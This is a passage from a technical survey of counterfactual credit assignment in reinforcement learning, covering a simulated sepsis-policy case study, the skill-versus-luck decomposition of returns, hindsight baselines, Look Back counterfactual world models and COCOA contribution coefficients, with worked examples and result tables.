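For learning a policy, Mesnard and colleagues argue, inaccurate counterfactuals are no cause for concern, because every coupling gives the same expected effect of switching policies. They would pick the coupling under which the effect varies least from patient to patient, here the shared ordering, whether or not it is true. Oberst and Sontag, however, want the individual differences themselves, to decide which cases a doctor should look at, and there a wrong coupling can send the doctor to the wrong patients. (Sokoban avoids the problem, because once the level is known, each sequence of moves has only one possible result.)

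### Debugging a sepsis policy

Oberst and Sontag tried their decomposition on a simulated treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step the policy can give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors) and mechanical ventilation, in any combination. A patient goes home, for a reward of 1, once all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. A patient with three abnormal vital signs dies, for a reward of −1. If neither happens within 20 steps, the reward is 0. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

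Oberst and Sontag deliberately designed the experiment so that the target policy would be worse than the behaviour policy. They generated 1,000 trajectories with a behaviour policy that could see every variable and was close to optimal, but took a random alternative action 5 per cent of the time. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the data, estimated an MDP by counting transitions in what remained, and used the best policy for that MDP as the target policy.

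Importance sampling with normalised weights, simulation, and replay with the Gumbel-max model nevertheless all gave a higher estimate of reward for the target policy than for the behaviour policy. The replay estimate was about as optimistic as the simulation estimate, as one would expect, since the model was built from counts of the same trajectories and left out a variable that matters.

To see how much this varied, Oberst and Sontag repeated the whole process 100 times without the replay estimate, and did the same with no variables hidden. The table gives mean rewards with 95 per cent intervals. "Held-out" means the episodes used for reweighting were not used to fit the model.

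| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy, observed | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| Target policy, reweighting, same data | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
| Target policy, reweighting, held-out data | 0.32 (−0.92 to 0.99) | −0.04 (−0.94 to 0.80) |
| Target policy, simulation | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
| Target policy, true value | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

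In the second column, where nothing is hidden, the learned policy was still worse than the behaviour policy, and simulation still overestimated its performance by a wide margin. The full model has 1,440 states and the reduced one has 144, so 1,000 trajectories provide much less data per state in the full model. Oberst and Sontag say the effects of hidden variables and small samples are hard to separate here.

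Although replay got the total wrong, its individual episodes helped identify which patients' cases to review. Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual trajectories for every patient and sorted the patients by their actual outcome and their most common outcome in the replays (death, discharge or neither). In 10 per cent of the trajectories, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have been discharged under the target policy. These are strong claims about particular patients, and a doctor can check them against the chart.

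For one of these patients, the target policy stopped treatment in all five replays and the patient soon went home. But the patient's record showed dangerously low glucose at several of the steps where the policy would have withheld treatment. The MDP had no glucose variable. Because glucose problems were fairly rare, stopping treatment when the other three signs were normal usually led to discharge in its data, and the target policy had learned to stop treatment in those cases.

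The diagnosis came from comparing a predicted recovery with a measurement the model had not been given. It did not depend on the coupling, although the coupling could affect which patients ended up in the suspicious 10 per cent. Replay made the comparison easier because each counterfactual trajectory matched the record until the actions first differed, in this case at step 2. A fresh simulation from the same starting state could have diverged earlier by chance.

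But simulation can expose similar errors. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary simulated trajectories with real hospital records, which requires no assumption about the coupling. They rebuilt a published sepsis policy from 20,090 intensive-care admissions and looked for patients with unusually aggressive recommended treatment or surprisingly good predicted outcomes.

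One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Her recorded state appeared 632 times in the data, and doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressors. The learned policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, a combination that doctors had chosen only six times. In two of five simulations from the model, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the drug, although doctors would first wean a patient off it and watch for problems.

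Another patient died of respiratory failure but survived in all five simulations. The patient's notes described advanced lung cancer. The model's state included vital signs, laboratory values and treatments, but not the tumour.

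## Separating the effect of an action from luck

Replaying old episodes shows how another policy would have performed. An agent improving its own policy has the narrower problem of separating the effect of each action from luck. Each return mixes the two, so even bad actions look good in a lucky episode.

### An exact split of the return

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show that every return is the sum of the value of the starting state, the effects of the agent's actions (skill) and the surprises of the environment (luck). If the reward is a fixed function of state and action,

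$$G_0=V^\pi(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}B^\pi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $B^\pi$ is how much better the next state turned out than one could expect after that action. Leaving out the superscript, $B_t=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t]$.

The derivation starts with a single step. The advantage is $A_t=r_t+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t]-V(s_t)$. Adding $\gamma B_t$ replaces the expected value of the next state with its actual value:

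$$A_t+\gamma B_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

We multiply the equation for each step by $\gamma^t$ and add up all the steps. The rewards add up to $G_0$. Each later value appears twice, with a plus sign as the value of the next state and a minus sign as the value of the current state, so it cancels. The only value left is $-V(s_0)$, and moving it to the other side gives the identity.

Pan and Schölkopf imagine the environment as a second agent, "nature", which sees the state and action and chooses the next state, and they interpret $B$ as nature's advantage function. The average of $A$ over the policy's choices is zero, as is the average of $B$ over nature's choices.

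In the patient example the reward itself is random, so the luck term is the difference between the actual and the expected reward. With the coin-tossing policy, the four possible cases are:

| | Value | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 0.65 | +0.15 | +0.20 | 1 |
| Treated, did not recover | 0.65 | +0.15 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Not treated, recovered | 0.65 | −0.15 | +0.50 | 1 |
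| Not treated, did not recover | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.50 | 0 |

In a fair lottery, every choice of numbers has the same expected reward, so the skill term is zero and a winner's prize is all luck.

The identity holds for any trajectory, even one that a different policy $\mu$ produced. Averaging it over the episodes of $\mu$ removes the luck terms and leaves $V^\mu(s_0)=V^\pi(s_0)+\mathbb{E}_\mu[\sum_t\gamma^tA^\pi_t]$, a known formula for comparing two policies. Pan and Schölkopf also use the identity to learn $V$, $A$ and $B$ together, fitting them so that the two sides match on recorded episodes while requiring $A$ and $B$ to average to zero. This method needs no importance weights and no knowledge of the behaviour policy. The requirement on $B$ is difficult to enforce because it involves the transition probabilities, which the method usually has to learn.

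The MDP determines every term in this split, so the split requires no coupling. The skill term is therefore the same for every untreated patient, including those whom treatment would not have helped.

The identity also shows why policy gradients are noisy. The usual weight on the action at step $t$, $G_t-V(s_t)$, equals that action's advantage plus the luck from step $t$ onwards and the advantages of all later actions. The extra terms average out only over many episodes.

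### Baselines that use hindsight

Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and wins them the game. An ordinary policy gradient would reinforce everything Alice did, because its baseline would assume an average teammate and an even chance of winning, and the win would exceed that baseline. After the game, Alice knows how good Megan is, and her own actions had no effect on Megan's skill. A baseline that took Megan's skill into account would have predicted a win and given Alice's actions almost no credit.

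To make this general, let $\Phi_t$ be a hindsight statistic, meaning any quantity computed from the whole trajectory, including what happened after step $t$. Let $V(s_t,\Phi_t)$ be the expected return given both the state and the statistic. If $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action $a_t$ given the state, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G_0]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G_t-V(s_t,\Phi_t)\big)\Big]$$

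and the new advantage estimate has a mean square no larger than the old one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-V(s_t,\Phi_t))^2\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-V(s_t))^2\big]$$

The gradient stays unbiased because learning $\Phi_t$ does not change the probabilities of the actions. The usual argument for a baseline therefore works separately for each value of $\Phi_t$. The inequality holds because extra information cannot make the best prediction of the return worse. (It concerns the advantage estimate. The variance of the gradient usually follows it, but also depends on how the errors line up with the actions.)

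If $\Phi_t$ depends on the action, multiplying the baseline by $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/P(a_t\mid s_t,\Phi_t)$ removes the bias, but the ratio can add variance. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) uses this kind of ratio, with the return as $\Phi_t$.

A small example shows how much hindsight can help. The current policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The good action adds 1 to the return and the bad one adds nothing. Noise then adds 10 or −10 with equal probability. The expected return is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one.

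With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage estimate is $\pm0.5\pm10$, and its mean square is $0.25+100=100.25$. If $\Phi$ reveals the noise, the baseline becomes 10.5 or −9.5, the estimate is exactly $\pm0.5$, and the mean square falls to 0.25. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the good action, the true gradient is 0.25, and every episode gives exactly that value when the baseline uses $\Phi$. Without hindsight, an episode gives $0.25\pm5$, and the agent needs 40,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

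If $\Phi$ reveals the action as well as the noise, the baseline predicts the return perfectly, the advantage estimate is always 0, and learning stops. The return itself is one such statistic, since a return of 11 or −9 can only follow the good action and a return of 10 or −10 only the bad one. If $\Phi$ contains the noise and a hint about the action that is right 80 per cent of the time, the average gradient shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. A low mean square is therefore evidence of a good baseline only if the statistic is also independent of the action.

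### Learning what counts as luck

Sometimes a designer knows a suitable statistic in advance. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, a baseline can use what the opponent saw at the time, which the agent's current action cannot have changed. Counterfactual credit assignment, the method of Mesnard and colleagues, instead learns the statistic from experience. A neural network, the hindsight network, reads the whole episode and outputs $\Phi_t$. Training combines four losses:

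- The baseline loss, $(G_t-V(s_t,\Phi_t))^2$, trains the hindsight network and the value function to predict the return.
- The predictor loss, $-\log h(a_t\mid s_t,\Phi_t)$, trains a separate classifier $h$ to guess the action from the state and the statistic.
- The independence loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the policy's action probabilities and the classifier's. It trains the hindsight network to remove whatever helps the classifier.
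- The policy loss updates the policy with the formula above, treating the advantage estimate as a fixed number.

The hindsight network and the classifier are trained with opposing objectives. If the classifier is poor, the independence loss can be low while $\Phi_t$ still contains information about the action, so the guarantee of an unbiased gradient depends on the classifier's accuracy.

Mesnard and colleagues tested this in a one-step problem. The agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and should answer with the same number. The reward is minus the squared error plus noise, and afterwards the agent receives a vector that mixes the number, its answer and the noise. As the noise grew, the ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while counterfactual credit assignment hardly changed. But with almost no noise, counterfactual credit assignment did worse than the ordinary method, because its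 statistic was not perfectly independent of the action and it wrongly attributed some of the reward to chance. Reducing the weight of the independence loss made the results much worse, as one would expect from the example with the hint.

Key-to-Door is a harder test because the relevant action comes long before its reward. In the first room the agent can pick up a key, which earns nothing. In the second it can collect ten apples. In the third it earns 1 for opening a door, but only if it has the key. In the high-variance version, the apples in an episode are worth either 1 each or 10 each. An agent that collects them all but ignores the key therefore earns 10 or 100, and its ordinary baseline is 55. Mesnard and colleagues compare the resulting advantage estimates:

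| Baseline | Key and door | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 46 | −44 |
| Ordinary | no | 45 | −45 |
| Hindsight | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Hindsight | no | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary estimate depends almost entirely on the apples. An actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy and an ordinary value baseline together, needed about three billion steps to reach an 80 per cent chance of opening the door. Counterfactual credit assignment learned to open it quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task. One version of the hindsight network allowed the researchers to see that it drew most on the steps just after the agent picked up an apple, and very little on the opening of the door.

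A third test interleaved up to six tasks in one episode, with rewards ranging from 2 to 100. Counterfactual credit assignment solved all of them within 500 million steps. After two billion steps, the actor-critic algorithm had still learned only the tasks with large rewards.

### Counterfactuals without a model of the environment

In an SCM, the return is a function of the state, the action and the noise. For any one action, the noise includes the randomness in the agent's later choices. Pan and Schölkopf's identity instead gives each later action its own skill term. No action affects the noise, so an agent that knew all of it could include it in the baseline. The hindsight statistic recovers part of the noise.

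Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under one further assumption, the learned values are counterfactuals. If $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action, then $Q(s,a,\phi)$, the average return of action $a$ among episodes with the same state and statistic, is the return that $a$ would have brought, given only the observation $\Phi_t=\phi$. The previous sections showed that ordinary data do not determine counterfactuals in general, but they do determine this one because it is conditioned only on information that is independent of the action. For the untreated patient who failed to recover, $\Phi$ could include the result of a blood test that treatment cannot alter, but not the failure to recover, which depends on treatment. So we cannot use the theorem to determine whether treatment would have saved this patient.

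The further assumption is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph makes them so. It can fail when, for example, an agent bets on a fair coin and $\Phi$ records whether it won. The agent wins half the time whichever side it picks, so $\Phi$ is independent of the bet, and the formula wrongly implies that an agent that won would also have won with the other bet. The policy gradient is still right, because neither bet is better on average and the estimate is zero. An unbiased gradient needs only statistical independence, but a correct counterfactual also needs the right causal structure.

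Quantile credit assignment, a later method from Mesnard and others, measures luck by where the return falls in the distribution of returns for the chosen action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) writes this quantile level as $\hat\tau=F_{s,a}(G)$, where $F_{s,a}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the return. The method matches a return at the 90th percentile for one action with the 90th-percentile return for each of the others. This matching is again an assumption, because it applies the running-total coupling to whole returns.

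### Editing an episode instead of imagining one

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Many agents use one to try out actions without taking them in the real environment. The model has to reproduce all of the environment's complexity, including the parts the agent cannot influence.

*Look Back* proposes a counterfactual world model that takes a recorded transition as well as a state and an action, and predicts the next state under the same noise as in that transition. Suppose an agent throws a ball and the wind shifts where it lands. If the agent aimed at 3 and the ball landed at 7, the wind shifted it by 4, so a throw aimed at 5 would have landed at 9. The counterfactual model only has to learn to apply the same shift to the new aim. An ordinary world model would have to learn the distribution of the wind, and even then could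 only estimate the shift on that particular throw.

There are two ways to train such a model. With a simulator, one can run two actions with the same random numbers and train the model to predict each outcome from the other. Without one, one can train an ordinary diffusion model on unpaired records to turn random noise into an image of the next state. To predict the outcome of a new action, one runs this model backwards to find the noise that would produce the recorded image under the recorded action, then forwards from that noise with the new action.

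The unpaired method can give exact counterfactuals even if the diffusion model has the wrong noise distribution, because it takes the noise from the record instead of sampling it. Buesing and colleagues found the same advantage in replaying real Sokoban levels. "Exact" here means exact for some SCM that fits the MDP, which may not be the true one.

*Look Back* proves that a counterfactual world model is easier to learn when the environment is hard to predict and the effects of actions are simple. With $N$ pairs of transitions and a set $\Omega$ of candidate models that includes the correct one, the expected error (in squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1) is at most

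$$\frac{1+\log|\Omega|}{N}$$

This bound does not depend on the noise distribution. In the worst case, an ordinary world model trained on the same $2N$ transitions can do no better than the best possible estimate of the distribution of the visible noise, which is the part of the noise that can be read off a transition. At the first step of an episode, the counterfactual model is guaranteed to do better in this worst-case comparison if the visible noise can take at least $34(1+\log|\Omega|)$ values, where $|\Omega|$ is the number of candidate models, and there are at least that many pairs. For a thousand candidate models, the threshold is about 270.

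Another sufficient condition compares distances. Let $A$ be the largest root-mean-square distance that a change of action moves the next state, and let $E$ be a distance by which two values of the noise separate it. At the first step, the counterfactual model does better if $E^2>192A^2(1+\log|\Omega|)$. This condition requires $E$ to be at least 14 times $A$. Both results are for the worst case over all noise distributions. Someone who already knows the form of the noise, such as that it is normal, may find an ordinary world model just as easy to learn.

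### REINFORCE Look Back

The learning algorithm, REINFORCE Look Back, builds its baseline from edited episodes. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method. At a state $s_t$ in a recorded episode, the algorithm generates $m-1$ alternatives in which the policy chooses its actions afresh but the environment's noise stays as it was. It then compares each return with the average of the others:

$$\hat g_t=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(G^{(j)}-b^{(j)}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^{(j)}\mid s_t),\qquad b^{(j)}=\frac1{m-1}\sum_{\ell\ne j}G^{(\ell)}$$

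An older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, uses the same formula but gives each alternative its own noise. In the example with noise of 10 or −10, when $m=2$ and the two actions differ, shared noise makes the returns differ by exactly 1, and the gradient estimate is 0.5. With separate noise, the estimate is 0.5, 10.5 or −9.5. When the two actions are the same, both methods give an estimate of 0. Both therefore average 0.25, the true gradient.

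The estimate is unbiased if the counterfactuals are exact for an SCM with independent noise. As with replay, the inferred noise has the right distribution across all records. A record and its edited version are therefore distributed like two runs that share the environment's noise but choose their actions separately. Neither run's return depends on the other's choices, so each return is a valid baseline for the other. Each run on its own is also an ordinary run of the policy.

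The argument holds for any SCM consistent with the MDP, even if it is not the true one, because all such SCMs give the recorded episodes the same distribution. If one edits the episodes with such an SCM $M$, the records and edits therefore have the same joint distribution as if $M$ had generated the records too.

The variance of the estimated effect depends on the SCM. Mesnard and colleagues illustrate this with three genetic types of patient, equally common and impossible to tell apart. In one model, type A always recovers, type B recovers only with a drug, and type C never recovers. In the other, A and B recover only with the drug and C only without it. Both models give recovery rates of 2/3 with the drug and 1/3 without. But when the drug's effect on a single patient is estimated from that patient's treatment and outcome, the mean square of the estimate is 1/6 in the first model and 1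 in the second.

*Look Back* separates two quantities that matter here. Let $V(u)$ be the policy's average return when the environment's noise is $u$. The standard deviation of $V(u)$, $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$, measures luck that falls on all actions alike. The other quantity, $\sigma_{\text{inter}}$, measures how much the effect of the actions changes with the noise. Sharing the noise cancels the luck, but it also means that a whole group sees the actions' effects under only one noise value. The new method is certain to have the lower variance if

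$$\sigma_{\text{luck}}\ge\big(1+\sqrt{m+4}\big)\,\sigma_{\text{inter}}$$

For groups of four, the factor is about 3.8.

Sharing noise can also increase variance. In one test where the noise decided which of two actions was better and there was no common luck, Look Back had 3.45 times the variance of Leave-One-Out. As common luck increased, the ratio fell to 1 at $\sigma_{\text{luck}}=1.58\,\sigma_{\text{inter}}$ and to 0.35 at $3\,\sigma_{\text{inter}}$.

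An experiment on RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, measured how much the choice of SCM matters in practice. It compared the running-total rule, under all six orders of the outcomes, with the Gumbel-max model. Every average gradient pointed in almost exactly the right direction. Compared with Leave-One-Out, the SCMs did not consistently reduce variance for a random policy, but they reduced it by a factor of 1.96 to 2.16 for a nearly optimal one. The SCMs differed little from one another, though RiverSwim has only two actions and three outcomes per step, which limits how far they can differ.

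### How well it works

The main one-step experiment resembles that of Mesnard and colleagues, except that the noise shifts the agent's answer. The table shows the variance of the gradient estimate at a uniformly random policy for two noise levels $\sigma$. Each method uses the same number of transitions. Relative bias is the size of the bias divided by the size of the true gradient.

| Method | Variance, σ = 30 | Relative bias | Variance, σ = 60 | Relative bias |
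|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a value baseline | 20,995 | none | 301,304 | none |
| Counterfactual credit assignment | 8,465 | 2.20 | 121,238 | 8.70 |
| Leave-One-Out, true simulations | 18,794 | none | 268,276 | none |
| Leave-One-Out, world model | 18,539 | 0.52 | 265,281 | 1.79 |
| Look Back, true counterfactuals | 1,551 | none | 5,989 | none |
| Look Back, counterfactual world model | 1,551 | 0.001 | 5,987 | 0.003 |

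This problem suits the new method because the variance due to luck grows with $\sigma^4$, while the variance due to the interaction grows only with $\sigma^2$. At $\sigma=0.1$, Look Back and Leave-One-Out had the same variance. The large bias of counterfactual credit assignment comes from *Look Back*'s own reimplementation. That method still learned better policies than REINFORCE at high noise, but its results differed widely between runs. Larger groups did not always help. At $\sigma=30$, Look Back's variance was about 1,540 with groups of four or eight but 4,242 with groups of 64, because larger groups meant fewer groups and so fewer independent noise values.

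A test without paired data used Chrome Dino, the browser game in which a dinosaur has to avoid cacti and birds. The researchers changed it so that jumping no longer solves nearly everything, and trained a diffusion model on 150,000 recorded decisions. When a new obstacle came into view, the edited frames mostly kept it as recorded, with an average pixel error of 2.3 in that part of the image on a scale of 0 to 255. The ordinary world model had to invent the obstacle, and its error was 9.6. The table gives averages and standard deviations over fifteen training runs:

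| Method | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a value baseline | 9.5 ± 14.7 | 90 ± 32 |
| Leave-One-Out, simulator | 7.3 ± 14.2 | 104 ± 29 |
| Leave-One-Out, world model | 7.9 ± 14.1 | 98 ± 28 |
| Look Back, simulator | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 114 ± 8 |
| Look Back, counterfactual world model | 3.8 ± 1.2 | 109 ± 19 |

The spreads are so large that the average collision rates are hard to tell apart with only fifteen runs. Look Back differed more clearly in how consistent it was from run to run. PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm that involves no counterfactuals, did just as well on collisions, at 3.3 ± 0.9. The diffusion model also slowed training, with a hundred updates taking 75 minutes, compared with 7 minutes using the game's own simulator.

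This experiment included a check for the kind of leak that stops learning. A classifier could predict the recorded action from the inferred noise 98 per cent of the time, so the noise was far from independent of the action. But the baseline receives the edited episode, from which the classifier predicted the recorded action only 53 per cent of the time, no better than from the preceding scene and the new action alone. The measured bias was also small, with its square below 2 per cent of the squared error of a single batch.

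On longer tasks, Look Back's advantage depended on which method it was compared with. In a simplified task-interleaving problem, Look Back with a learned model succeeded in 99.99 per cent of cases after about a million steps, compared with 94 per cent for Leave-One-Out with a world model and 82 per cent without one. In a simplified Key-to-Door task, it reached 98.2 per cent, about the same as PPO's 98.1 per cent.

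The proofs behind Look Back require noise to be drawn independently at every step. A hidden quantity that lasts for a whole episode, such as the value of the apples in the original Key-to-Door, violates this assumption unless the state includes it. Counterfactual credit assignment does not need the assumption, because its statistic can use the entire episode.

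## Asking whether a reward would have come anyway

A hindsight baseline subtracts an estimate of luck from the whole return. One can instead estimate, for each later reward, how much an earlier action changed the chance of getting it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* does this by working backwards, estimating how likely it is that the agent had taken the action, given a later outcome.

### From outcome back to action

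Suppose an agent either takes a key or leaves it, with equal probability. A door further on then opens with probability 0.9 if the agent has the key and 0.1 if it does not, because somebody occasionally leaves the door unlocked. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the door opens. In 100 episodes, the door opens on average 45 times with the key and 5 times without it. Learning that the door opened therefore raises the probability that the agent took the key from 0.5 to 45/50, or 0.9.

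This second probability is the hindsight distribution, $h(a\mid s,u)$, the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ given that outcome $u$ followed. The joint probability of action and outcome can be written in two ways:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\,P(u\mid s,a)=P(u\mid s)\,h(a\mid s,u)$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi(a\mid s)\,P(u\mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule in the form the method uses:

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(u\mid s,a)}{P(u\mid s)}$$

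The ratio is above 1 if the action makes the outcome more likely than it is under the policy, below 1 if the action makes it less likely, and 1 if the action makes no difference.

In the main version of the method, the outcome is the state $s_k$ that the agent reaches $k$ steps later. A Q-value adds up the rewards of future states, weighted by their probabilities after action $a$. Replacing each of those probabilities with the probability under the policy times the ratio gives

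$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,r_k\Big]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The expectation covers ordinary episodes, whatever their first action was, so an episode also gives information about actions the agent did not take.

In one small test, the agent could follow a long chain of states to a goal or take a shortcut. When the policy rarely chose the shortcut, the hindsight method estimated the shortcut's advantage from 1,000 episodes more accurately than the standard method did. In another test, the first choice decided the final reward, but noisy rewards came in between, and the state-based method handled the noise best.

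A second version uses the whole return $G$ as the outcome and multiplies it by $1-\pi(a\mid s)/h(a\mid s,G)$ to estimate the advantage. It did no better than the standard method in the test with noisy rewards, since the return contains all the noise. It can also be biased when a return that is possible from a state is impossible after one of the actions, a case the proof excludes. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with two actions that always give rewards of 1 and −2, which the policy chooses with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The true advantages are 1 and −2, but the formula gives 1/3 and −4/3, even with the exact hindsight distribution. For a policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of the first action, the resulting gradient is 0.37 instead of 0.67.

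### Contribution coefficients

The method of Meulemans and colleagues, counterfactual contribution analysis or COCOA, keeps the ratio but changes the outcome. It asks about the reward itself, or about the object that produced it, instead of the state in which the agent received it. The contribution coefficient of action $a$ to a rewarding outcome $u$ is

$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{\sum_{k\ge1}P(u_{t+k}=u\mid s_t=s,a_t=a)}{\sum_{k\ge1}P(u_{t+k}=u\mid s_t=s)}-1=\frac{h(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1$$

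The sums run over all later steps, so it does not matter when the outcome occurs. For the door, the two routes give:

| Action | Chance of the reward | Forward route | Hindsight probability | Hindsight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0.9 | 0.9/0.5 − 1 = +0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9/0.5 − 1 = +0.8 |
| Leave the key | 0.1 | 0.1/0.5 − 1 = −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1/0.5 − 1 = −0.8 |

The two routes use identical numbers here only because the policy takes the key half the time and the door also opens half the time. If the policy took the key one time in five, the door would open in 26 per cent of episodes, and the agent would have had the key in 69 per cent of those. The forward route would then give $0.9/0.26-1$ and the hindsight route $0.69/0.2-1$, both about 2.46. A coefficient therefore describes an action relative to a particular policy and changes as the agent learns.

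Suppose the agent also collects apples on the way to the door, worth a total of either 10 or 100 with equal probability. The key doesn't change the probability of either total, so the coefficient of either action is 0.

The coefficients replace the return in the policy gradient:

$$\hat g=\sum_t\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,r_t+\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\sum_{k\ge1}w(s_t,a,u_{t+k})\,r_{t+k}\Big]$$

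This estimate is unbiased if the coefficients are exact and the outcome $u$ contains everything that helps to predict the reward. If the only parameter is the log-odds of taking the key, each episode in which the door opens contributes 0.4 and every other episode contributes 0. The average is 0.2, which is the true gradient. An episode in which the door happened to be unlocked also contributes 0.4, which makes taking the key more likely even though the agent got the reward without it. The estimate has a variance of 0.04. The ordinary policy gradient, with the expected return as its baseline, has the same average but a variance of about 506, nearly all of it from the apples.

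### Why whole states are too detailed

This advantage disappears if the outcome is the whole state. The state records whether the agent has the key, because the agent needs to know this. When the agent picks an apple while holding the key, the state shows that it must have taken the key. The hindsight probability of that action is 1, and its coefficient is $1/0.5-1=+1$. The formula therefore credits taking the key with the apple rewards. Each episode contributes half the total return, with a plus sign if the agent took the key and a minus sign if it did not. This is the ordinary policy gradient without a baseline, and its variance is about 1,276. Subtracting a baseline from the estimated action values does not help, because a constant cancels in the sum over actions.

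Meulemans and colleagues prove that the state-based estimate always reduces to REINFORCE when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. For problems with one decision and one final reward, they also prove that the variance is lowest when the outcome is just the reward, rises as the outcome includes more information about the state, and is highest for REINFORCE. They measured the same pattern in longer problems built as trees, where they could vary how much a state revealed about past actions.

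They compare playing the violin, where a slightly different finger position changes the note, with playing a keyboard, where it usually does not matter where on the key the finger lands. State-based credit treats both cases alike, crediting a movement for putting the finger in one exact position even if many other positions would have produced the same note. The problem is extreme for agents with a memory, because their internal state summarises everything they have done.

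Rewards can also be too detailed. If each state has its own slightly different reward, the reward identifies the state, and the variance is high again. Grouping similar rewards or adding noise to them lowers the variance but introduces some bias.

### Comparison with exact gradients

The main experiment uses a one-dimensional version of the Key-to-Door task, with a treasure behind the door. On the longest track, the treasure is worth 0.04 and each apple is worth 0.02 or 0.18. The environment is small enough to compute the true policy gradient, Q-values and coefficients, so the experiment can separate errors in an estimator's formula from errors in what it has learned.

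With exact coefficients, reward-based COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a method that used exact Q-values. The state-based and return-based hindsight methods barely improved on REINFORCE even with exact hindsight probabilities, so learning those probabilities more accurately would not have fixed their poor performance.

When neural networks learned the coefficients and values, COCOA needed fewer episodes than every alternative, including the method based on Q-values. A Q-value has to predict the apples and the treasure together, while a coefficient only has to reflect that the key is irrelevant to the apples. When the researchers compared the estimators on the same episodes, COCOA had the highest signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared size of the true gradient divided by the mean squared error of the estimate. As the track grew from 20 to 100 steps, this ratio stayed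 fairly stable for COCOA and fell for the others.

COCOA also did best in a simplified version of the task-interleaving problem, where the reward for a choice arrives only after the agent has faced other tasks. The learned coefficients correctly linked each reward to choices in the same task. These environments are small and designed to isolate credit assignment, so the results are better evidence for the explanation of the variance than for COCOA's performance at scale.

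### Learning the coefficients

The networks are trained as classifiers to predict which action the agent took, given a state and a later rewarding outcome. Dividing the predicted probability of an action by the policy's probability of that action gives the ratio. This is usually easier than learning to predict future states, because there are far fewer actions than states. But the correct prediction changes with the policy, so old data become misleading. Meulemans and colleagues therefore give the network the policy's current outputs as an extra input, which builds on an idea in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They also describe learning the ratio by training a classifier to tell hindsight actions from ordinary ones, or by predicting how often each later state will occur.

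COCOA has two variants. COCOA-reward identifies an outcome by its numerical reward. COCOA-feature trains a network to predict rewards and uses that network's internal features to identify the rewarding object. The difference matters when two objects give the same reward. Suppose half of all episodes contain an extra apple worth 1, the same as the door. The expected number of rewards of 1 is then 1.4 with the key and 0.6 without it, so COCOA-reward's coefficients shrink from ±0.8 to ±0.4. If the coefficients are exact, the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.02, but smaller coefficients are harder to learn. When the researchers gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, COCOA-reward became noticeably worse, while COCOA-feature still worked well.

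COCOA-feature also adapted almost immediately when the treasure turned poisonous after 60,000 episodes, because what it had learned about reaching the treasure was still true. The methods based on value functions had to relearn the value of every state that led to the treasure.

Both variants learn only from outcomes that carry a reward, which is a serious limit when rewards are rare. A known causal structure can reduce how much they have to learn. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) uses such a structure to make the original hindsight method more efficient, and the modified method outperformed a standard method on several tasks.

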